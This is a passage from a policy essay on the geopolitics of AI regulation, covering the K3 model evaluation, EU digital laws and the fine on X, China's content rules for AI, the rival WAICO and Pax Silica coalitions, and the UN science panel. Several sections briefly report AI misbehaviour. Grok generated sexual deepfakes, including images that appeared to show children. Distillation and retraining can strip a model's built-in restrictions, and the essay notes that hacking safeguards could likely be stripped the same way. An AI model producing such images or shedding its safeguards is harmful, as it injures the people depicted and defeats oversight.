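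Their silence about the test is not evidence that they accepted it. A report that a Chinese model trails American ones contains no accusation, so they had less reason to respond to it than to the copying charge, which came with threats of sanctions.

Others soon used the test in that dispute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the weak hacking scores fitted the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its outputs would have had few examples of hacking to learn from. But a company that had put less effort into its model's hacking skills would get the same scores. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the essay against a ban, thought that the Anthropic model in question had come out too late to have been used to train K3. The institutes had not designed their test to detect copying, and it can't show whether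 K3 was trained on Anthropic's outputs.

Beijing attacked British credibility in November over a separate matter, the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast that China was "highly likely" to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the forecast a smear without evidence and said it would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). She wanted new rules under the United Nations instead.

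Mao did not mention the AI Security Institute, which had not made the forecast. China also has an obvious interest in discrediting a government that accuses it of hacking, but her remark points to a real weakness. Outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind the forecast, while anyone with enough hardware can repeat part of the K3 test. A foreign audience that sees both as "the British view" may discount the test along with the forecast. Pakistan's immunisation programme suffered in a similar way because of a drive it had not run, though that drive really was deceptive.

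### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and in July 2026 it was promoting an AI organisation of its own. Because Kenya and Singapore belong, the Network is not purely a group of Western allies. The American essayist also wanted India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan to take part in joint testing. Including Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, would almost certainly lead China to reject the results.

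In late 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a move towards rigorous, comparable ways of evaluating AI. Governments that disagree about which risks matter can more easily agree on how to run a test, so the narrower aim probably helped keep the members together.

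The members have run joint tests as well as held discussions. In July 2025 the British institute reported a joint exercise to improve methods of evaluating AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking threats. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). The British institute announced it on the same day as the K3 results.

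The document covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, and tells testers to do the following:

- state in advance what they want to measure and what they are leaving out;
- score every model's answers by the same criteria, even if they adapt the prompts to bring out each model's best performance;
- check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample of answers;
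- record each change they make to the test along the way.

These rules are sensible, and a third country could use them to question a report it distrusts. But the guidance does not cover how to test safeguards or interpret results, and it leaves the special problems of testing AI agents to other guides. The K3 findings depended on agents carrying out long attacks, on safeguards that failed to stop them, and on a judgement about what the scores mean. Testers would therefore need other guidance on most of what made the K3 test contentious.

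The Network also can't vouch for a member's results. Two members ran the K3 test, and the other eight did not put their names to it. Members also have limited access to each other's evidence. Thurnherr advised the British and American institutes to share testing standards and software with the Network by default, but to hold back unreleased models and results from before a model's launch, since leaks could help rivals and would make AI companies lose trust in the institutes. She considered results published after launch a grey area. Her advice makes sense for closed models, but it means Kenya or Singapore must trust the two leading institutes' findings without seeing all the evidence.

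That obstacle largely disappears for open-weight models, so any member with the hardware could test K3 itself and publish under its own name. A result from Singapore's institute, whether it confirmed or contradicted the earlier one, would mean more to a reader in Jakarta than a second American or British result. Disclosure would help with closed models. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute used a post for the Network to argue for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous material such as weapons-related data and methods of breaking safeguards. The names of the American models in the K3 test do not obviously fall under either exception.

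The Network's guidance draws heavily on a draft standard from NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, alongside work from Singapore and others. NIST has long experience with measurement, and the members may have started from the best text available. However, the American institute's official tasks include securing American dominance of international AI standards, and a government outside the Network could see the shared method as American.

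## Rules on AI and online content called censorship or propaganda

American officials call the European Union's law on online platforms censorship, and Western researchers describe what Chinese AI models say about politics as propaganda. The United States now has its own rules on political bias in AI, which look partisan from abroad. But when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 for making sexual images of real people, regulators in Europe and California opened their own investigations. The kind of harm a rule addresses explains much of this difference in reactions, but not all of it, because American officials have also attacked European rules that have little to do with speech.

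### The Digital Services Act and the fine on X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU law and national law. It requires platforms to act on illegal content and to let users appeal against removals. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including harm to "civic discourse" and elections. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

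The duty to reduce risks gives the American charge some basis. "Civic discourse" is a vague term, and a platform afraid of a large fine might remove lawful posts to be safe. Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the law, added to the suspicion in August 2024. Hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, which Musk owns, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of his duties over harmful content. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording, but an EU official had still invoked the law over an interview with an American presidential candidate.

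The fine on X is a poor example of censorship. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA penalty, €120 million, partly because X's blue checkmarks could expose users to scams, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The checkmark had once meant that X had verified the account, but now anyone could buy one. The other two breaches concerned X's register of advertisements and researchers' access to its public data. X could have corrected all three breaches without deleting any posts.

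Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026) reported that the company had six months to carry them out. X was also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. Brett Shumate, a senior department official, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

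The territorial complaint is weak where it concerns what Europeans see, since X offers its service in Europe. Americans can more reasonably object to indirect effects. The EU has 450 million consumers, and companies often find it simpler to apply its standards everywhere, as Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* explains. A platform could therefore change for Americans because of a law they had no vote on. Any large market can have this effect, including the American one.

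### Visa bans

The US government responded to European regulation by restricting who could enter the country. In May 2025, Rubio said that foreign officials had acted against American companies and residents where they had "no authority to do so" (Rubio, 2025, *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*). That December, the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). Two of the campaigners run HateAid, a German group that is a "trusted flagger", so platforms must prioritize its reports of illegal content. The other two were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index.

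Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused the five of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American views. *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the State Department accepted that their conduct "may have been legal" in their own countries, so its objection was to effects in America. But the United States was also using its power to influence policy abroad by punishing Europeans for lawful work at home. European leaders called the bans "an act of repression" (ABA Journal, *Europe condemns U.S. move to bar individuals over tech monitoring*), and Melford's organisation called them government censorship.

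An American court partly agreed with the critics. On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended enforcement of the visa policy against researchers, fact-checkers and content moderators, according to *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the researchers who sued. Boasberg found that the policy probably violated the constitutional right to free speech by discriminating by viewpoint. He wrote that researchers could fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation", Raymond reported for Reuters. The case continues. The ruling is good evidence for the critics' view because an American judge made it under American free speech law, and European interests had no part in it.

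### Tariffs and the charge of a tax on American firms

Washington's complaint about money is mainly about another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates competition. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick offered the EU "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if it rolled back its technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The American tariff on European steel and aluminium was then 50%. Eunews (2025) reported that the American delegation complained that the EU often set its thresholds so that they caught almost only American companies.

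*Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) lists six "gatekeepers" under the DMA. Five are American, and the sixth is China's ByteDance, which owns TikTok. This doesn't show that anyone aimed the thresholds at American companies, because the largest platforms in Europe are mostly American and any rule based on size would catch them.

*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked Trump in July 2026 to open a trade investigation into both laws. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. Trump announced an investigation the next day and said that America was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that EU fines on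 Google alone had exceeded 2% of the EU's budget, as quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). The new fine was about 0.25% of the $403 billion in revenue that Google's parent company earned the year before. Unlike a tax, it was a penalty that Google could have avoided by complying with the law.

That Chinese article quotes the trade specialist Yan Guangpu, who notes that American tariffs would hurt European exporters with no connection to technology. A dispute about app stores could harm a steelworker in Germany. This makes the tariff threat useful to Washington, but also makes the American argument about free speech look like a bargaining position.

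The EU has refused to weaken its digital laws in exchange for trade concessions. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice president, said the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the rules as democratically adopted (Bloomberg, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*, 2025). In April 2026 he offered a "digital dialogue" that would leave legislation unchanged (Euronews, 2026).

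By late 2026 neither side had given way. In October Washington repeated that it would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The DMA is a competition law, which suggests that money mattered at least as much as speech. In November USTR (2026) proposed action against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules. The same month, the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA. It had made similar findings in 2025 against the Chinese shopping sites AliExpress and Temu, so the law has not been enforced only against American companies.

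### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act reaches further than the DSA in one respect, because it can apply even to a company with no European office if Europeans use its system's output. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Most of the AI Act covers areas such as product safety and documentation, but it also requires companies to mark machine-generated content. China has required labels on such content since September 2025, so this kind of rule appeals to governments with very different views of free speech.

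American companies were more divided than their government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The signatories may have wanted an easier relationship with the regulator, but their choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law exists to harm American firms.

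Europeans may also suspect their own institutions of serving a foreign power. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, and in Eunews's view the package already favoured American multinationals. The Commission published it days before Lutnick arrived to demand looser rules, and European critics could easily read it as a concession. European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a delay, so American pressure isn't the only explanation.

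### China's rules and the models that carry them

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must test whether a model refuses at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a second list, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A model that refused every sensitive question would fail the test, so it must learn to give acceptable answers. This may explain why Chinese models often repeat the official line instead of refusing to answer.

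The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. But developers often publish the weights of models they have trained to pass these tests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the restrictions too. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of newly published models adapted from an existing model were based on a Chinese one. These figures don't measure how often people ask the models about politics.

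The American institute and the European researchers asked different questions, but both found that Chinese models repeat party positions. It is less clear whether models built from them do the same. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT distilled DeepSeek's V4 Flash into a "student" model, then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that was not, so the researchers could separate political censorship from a general tendency to refuse.

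When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of the camps. The student model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Across the test, the student model had not inherited the DeepSeek model's censorship.

CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not say why the restrictions disappeared. It sells distilled models to businesses, so it has some interest in showing that distillation is safe, although the models it ships do not use Chinese models. The judges were AI models from four American companies and may share American assumptions about what a neutral answer is. Those assumptions matter little for a factual question such as whether the camps existed, but they could matter for disputed questions.

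The experiment also provides little evidence about most of the adapted models that Meinhardt and colleagues counted. Developers usually make these by fine-tuning, which means training the Chinese weights a little further, so the original restrictions remain unless the new training removes them. A distilled model can start from different weights and learn only from the answers it is shown. The Swedish report's finding that the official line is hard to remove could therefore also be true.

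Developers can remove the restrictions with some effort. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that China censors. It named the model R1 1776, a reference to American independence that fits poorly with the aim of removing national bias. Albergotti adds that if developers can remove censorship this easily, they can probably remove safeguards against hacking too.

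Tests that cover only Chinese models can also make a common fault look specifically Chinese. On the CSIS benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 gave more aggressive advice than two American models, GPT-4o and Claude, but its advice was similar to that of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. A reader who saw only the comparison with GPT-4o and Claude might have attributed the difference to Chinese influence. All the models, including DeepSeek, recommended tougher action to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China.

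### American rules on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), in which it includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in historical images, a fault that people of any politics could recognise.

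In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. They must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

The federal order is much milder than China's rules. It covers only what the federal government buys, and a company that refuses its terms can still sell its model to everyone else. The order is also easier to defend than a law that binds private platforms, because any buyer may choose what to purchase.

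The order's definition of neutrality is its most doubtful part when seen from abroad. Brazil reserves university places for Black students, and South Africa has laws to increase Black ownership of companies. Both policies assume that racism can be built into institutions. Washington has classed this assumption as a dogma that a neutral model should avoid, so officials in either country might reasonably conclude that the order replaces one set of political views with another.

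The order could also affect people abroad, much as China's rules do. Companies usually train one main model and sell it everywhere, so a change made to win federal contracts might also change the answers users get in São Paulo. The same day he signed the order, Trump signed another to promote exports of American AI and released his AI Action Plan. The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to AI risks, which organisations in other countries also use. Nobody seems to have measured whether the order has changed the answers American models give foreigners, so there is much less evidence for this worry than for the equivalent worry about Chinese models.

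In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Americans who call European enforcement censorship would presumably also call it censorship if a European prosecutor investigated a company over its chatbot's opinion of a European leader.

### Grok and sexual deepfakes

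In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or in sexual situations. Grok would undress women in photographs on request, and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose head the United States had just barred, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

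On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator said it had already written to X and xAI, and that their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok a few days later.

The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks in January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February on condition that X kept its promises. Because the blocks ended once the company addressed the problem, outsiders could see that they had served their stated purpose. A government with a political motive for silencing a foreign chatbot would have had little reason to lift them.

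The British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general also opened investigations into the same harm that month, and the EU opened one under the DSA, the law that American officials call censorship. The United States already had a federal law against sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. It requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, which is faster than the DSA usually requires.

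### Contested politics, foreign reach and shared harms

These cases suggest that a content rule loses legitimacy abroad when it concerns contested politics or affects people outside the legislator's territory, and keeps it when everyone recognises the harm. Grok is a fairly good test of this, because governments have restricted it for different reasons. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan. The US State Department has criticised Turkey, Australia and the EU for suppressing political speech, according to SAN's *State dept warns countries over coercing US tech companies into censorship*. Indonesia and Malaysia went further and blocked the whole chatbot, but drew far less protest.

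| Rule or action | Harm it addresses | Effect outside the territory | Reaction abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on X | Scams, hidden advertising | Possible changes to X worldwide | US government calls it overreach |
| China's rules for AI | Political dissent | Through published weights | Charges of propaganda, but wide use of the models |
| US order on "woke AI" | Political bias | Possible, unmeasured | Doubts about its neutrality |
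| US visa bans | Alleged censorship of Americans | Direct | European governments condemn them |
| Blocks on Grok | Sexual deepfakes | None | Other regulators investigate too |

The fine on X is a weak example of a safety measure losing legitimacy because it is seen as a foreign tool. The American government treats the fine as an attack, but scams are not a contested harm, and Human Rights Watch's *Trump’s Selective War on Censorship* (2026) concludes that the European rules are "not about censorship at all". The Google fine is an even weaker example, since it had nothing to do with speech. In both cases an American company had to pay, and a government with a strong interest in its companies may object whatever the rule is about. Such objections are weak evidence of what ordinary Americans believe.

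A rule that applies abroad seems to cause trouble mainly when people already dispute its purpose. American law requires platforms to report images of child sexual abuse to a clearing house in the United States. Most of the reports concern users in other countries, and the clearing house passes them to police there. The law affects people almost everywhere, and governments accept it because nearly all of them want to stop the abuse. The EU's data protection law also covers foreign companies with European customers, and many countries have copied it.

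Chinese models are a different kind of exception. Their rules concern contested politics and have effects across borders, but developers keep choosing the models because they are free to adapt and good enough for many tasks. Using Qwen to sort invoices doesn't mean accepting the Communist Party's view of Taiwan, so wide use shows only that people can reject a product's rules and still use it.

People can agree that something is harmful and still disagree about which remedy is fair. When British ministers suggested in January 2026 that Ofcom could block X over images generated by Grok, the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna threatened sanctions against Britain, and Musk accused the government of wanting an excuse for censorship. Few people defended the images, and the dispute was about blocking a whole platform, including its political debate, to stop one feature.

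A government can also use a popular rule for other purposes. American civil liberties groups warned that people could use the Take It Down Act to get lawful material removed, because platforms have little time to check requests. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, Trump promised to sign the bill and said he would use it for himself too, claiming that nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but a foreign official who wanted to use such a law for himself could copy it word for word and point to its near-unanimous support in Congress.

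## Rival international AI organisations and the countries between them

On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. By mid-August it had 38 members. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, and that month Reuters reported that American diplomats had drafted a letter telling 35 governments they could not belong to both. Neither group tests AI models, but they matter to safety because a government that depends on one camp for chips, training or trade has reason to doubt what the other camp's testers report. The United Nations and Britain support scientific reviews meant for every country, but the US government has declined to back either review.

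### WAICO's charter

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Its founding agreement lists four purposes, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece: making AI available to all, cooperating on its development, narrowing the gap between countries with and without the technology, and dealing with AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI.

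WAICO's functions are mostly about development. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, help members train people, encourage open-source work, and align members' rules and technical standards. Safety is a stated aim, but WAICO currently has no procedure for pursuing it. Its functions cover only civilian AI and do not include testing models or inspecting companies. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, can create subsidiary bodies and could set up a testing body later.

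Formally, China has no special power. The Council decides by consensus where it can. Otherwise, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. If 26 of the 38 members attended and voted, 18 could pass a decision that China opposed. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

The funding rules leave more room for influence. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of members and a separate class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its purposes, so a Chinese AI company could become a donor. If most of its money came from China, WAICO would face the same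 doubts as the World Bank does over its biggest donors. The Council has not yet set the scale, so nobody can tell whether this will happen.

The agreement takes effect, and WAICO can legally begin work, once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so (Xinhua, 2026). At that point WAICO needed two more ratifications. Magliveras worries that an organisation could start with three members and never grow much beyond them.

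### Why some see it as a Chinese instrument

Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, described its founding as a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the same speech, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These gifts come from Beijing rather than from WAICO's budget, but a government that receives them may hesitate to vote against China.

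Chinese influence would probably matter most in technical standards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. It leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards. Most of them have little AI technology of their own, so when they align their standards, China will often be the only country with a finished product and a draft standard. The United States can't object very convincingly, since it openly seeks to dominate the same standards.

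China also offers governments a principle they like. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a position paper China took to the UN in July asks countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and lets each choose its own path. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in India's World that Beijing hopes the Global South will accept its "state-centric governance vision of technology". A government that uses AI against its own people can also use the principle of non-interference to deflect foreign criticism.

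The membership only partly supports the suspicion. No Western country has joined, while Russia, Iran, Belarus and Myanmar have. But the members also include Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal, which are hard to describe as Beijing's clients, and Kenya, which also belongs to the Network of AI institutes that Britain coordinates. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance plan Xi had proposed in 2023. His presence gave the organisation some respectability but no UN authority.

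So far the case against WAICO rests on who founded it, who hosts it and who can afford to pay for it. It has not yet made a rule or published a finding that anyone could examine for bias.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members get access to joint investments, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). The declaration is not binding. By October it had 25 signatories, including Japan, Australia, South Korea and India. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a looser American "AI Opportunity Statement", which commits them only to a shared vision with the United States.

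Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (August 2026) reported that Washington planned to exclude countries from its coalition if they also joined the rival one. In an undated draft letter to the 35 governments, American officials wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," but did not name China. The State Department refused to discuss "purportedly leaked internal documents".

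There is no public sign that Washington sent the letter. A week after the leak, the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, 2026). In September, The Astana Times (2026), citing Reuters, reported that American officials had not decided whether or when to send it.

Pax Silica does not claim to be a safety body, so the letter did not directly compromise any safety measure. But Pax Silica and AI safety share officials. Michael Kratsios, to whom the American testing institute's senior staff may soon report, came to New Delhi to welcome India into Pax Silica, according to Ratna's *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*. If the same government tells a foreign minister that Chinese models are unsafe and that friends of China may lose their place in its coalition, the minister will find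 it hard to consider the two messages separately.

### Kazakhstan's answer

Kazakhstan caused the alarm in Washington. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration there in June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. No other country is known to have joined both. Kazakhstan still belonged to both on 22 October, when the London defence institute RUSI published *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

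Kazakhstan needs American technology most urgently. Both of its national supercomputers run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. An American developer plans a $10 billion data centre there, and the two main Kazakh-language models use weights published by Meta. China supplies other technology. In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev argued that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, and he praised China for setting up WAICO.

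Kazakhstan could probably ignore the threat safely because the United States needs it too. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators. Most governments that might want to join both groups have nothing comparable to bargain with, so Kazakhstan's success in staying out of the quarrel is weak evidence of what would happen to, say, Senegal.

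### Does safety hold poorer countries back?

Many people in the countries between the camps suspect that talk of AI safety protects whoever is already ahead. In their view, rich countries built their AI industries with few restrictions and began warning of the dangers only once they had taken the lead, so limits on chips or on publishing model weights would preserve the present ranking. India has made a similar argument about nuclear weapons for decades. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as "nuclear apartheid" because it let five countries keep their bombs and forbade everyone else to build any.

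Some evidence supports the AI version. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, justified on security grounds, that exempted 18 allies and limited how many advanced chips about 120 other countries could buy. India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia all fell under the limit. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, days before companies had to comply, but officials in those four countries had already seen which group their countries were in. Two months later, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Brazil was among the first to sign the WAICO agreement.

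The complaint is also about priorities. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, observe that governments from Nairobi to Jakarta increasingly treat AI as a practical tool for public services and economic growth. An official whose district hospital has no radiologist may see research on AI escaping human control as somebody else's concern.

Some countries that resent Western rules also distrust China. India stayed out of WAICO, a decision that Manoj P V of the Indian think tank CPPR has examined, and joined Pax Silica instead. Kapoor and Saad expect many countries with little AI capacity to turn to China, but they see a dilemma for countries such as India that have yet to build their own systems and fear depending on a supplier. These countries would face much the same problem with an American supplier as with a Chinese one.

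Most safety rules for advanced models would not affect developers in poorer countries, which is one of several good replies to the argument that safety holds those countries back. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a scale that no African or Latin American company is known to have reached. Testing requirements for such models apply to OpenAI and Moonshot. This reply fails, however, for limits on chips and open weights. The Kazakh models exist because Meta published its weights, and they would not exist if publishing weights had been banned in the name of safety. The argument is therefore much stronger against controls on access than against testing.

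Another reply is that standards can help latecomers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes that countries share open-weight models, representative datasets and licences, with safety and consent built in from the start. It makes the sensible prediction that this would lower barriers for local developers. A hospital in Lagos would presumably be more willing to buy a Nigerian model that had passed a test the hospital recognised.

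Some of the strongest calls for caution also come from these regions. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance and works in South Africa, said "I don't see why the technology can't slow down" and asked whose idea of its speed everyone was listening to, as quoted in Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*. Like Lula, she objects that a few countries decide for the rest, but her complaint points to the opposite remedy, since a slower race would leave less catching up to do. In September 2025, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced in a speech at the UN a call for binding international limits on the most dangerous uses of AI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok before any Western government acted, because the victims were their own citizens.

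The disagreement is mostly about the terms of cooperation, as it was over Indonesia's bird flu samples. Like Indonesia, governments that join WAICO for its training courses seem to want something in return for their cooperation.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN offers two forums that belong to neither camp. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. Magliveras is dismissive of both because they cannot produce binding law and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. A separate UN-backed network of AI training centres opened in Geneva the same month with China's support, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), so countries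 can get training without going through WAICO.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. About a hundred experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write it. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The secretary-general proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers; about 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers |
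| Who pays for the secretariat | The UN, from its existing budget | The British government, through its AI Security Institute |
| United States | Voted against the appointments | Backed the first edition but not the second |
| China | Voted in favour | Nominated an adviser |

The UN panel has the better claim to represent everyone. Its members serve as individuals, not as delegates, and no country may have more than two, a limit that guards against the imbalance that hurt the UN's climate panel in its early years. Two Americans and two Chinese serve on it. The General Assembly approved the list of members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, and the American delegate accused the UN of overreach. The panel has no large budget of its own and depends on the UN, to which the United States and China together owe more than two-fifths of regular contributions.

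The Safety Report looks more vulnerable to the charge of being a foreign tool, because the institute that houses its secretariat has ties to the American testers and to British intelligence. But Bengio and the writers control the text, and advisers nominated by China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia can comment on drafts. The report also summarises published research, so sceptics can check its sources. Washington's refusal to back the second edition hurt the report's influence, but it also makes it hard to argue that Britain runs the report on America's behalf. Russia has never taken part.

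### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two powers also deal with each other directly. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, and in the same statement it rejected the American charges about distillation. Earlier talks had modest results. At the first round, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, though, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

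Other countries could gain a good deal from such talks. Each side has a strong reason to block a false verdict against its own companies, so a safety finding that both sides endorsed would be harder to dismiss than one signed by Britain and America.

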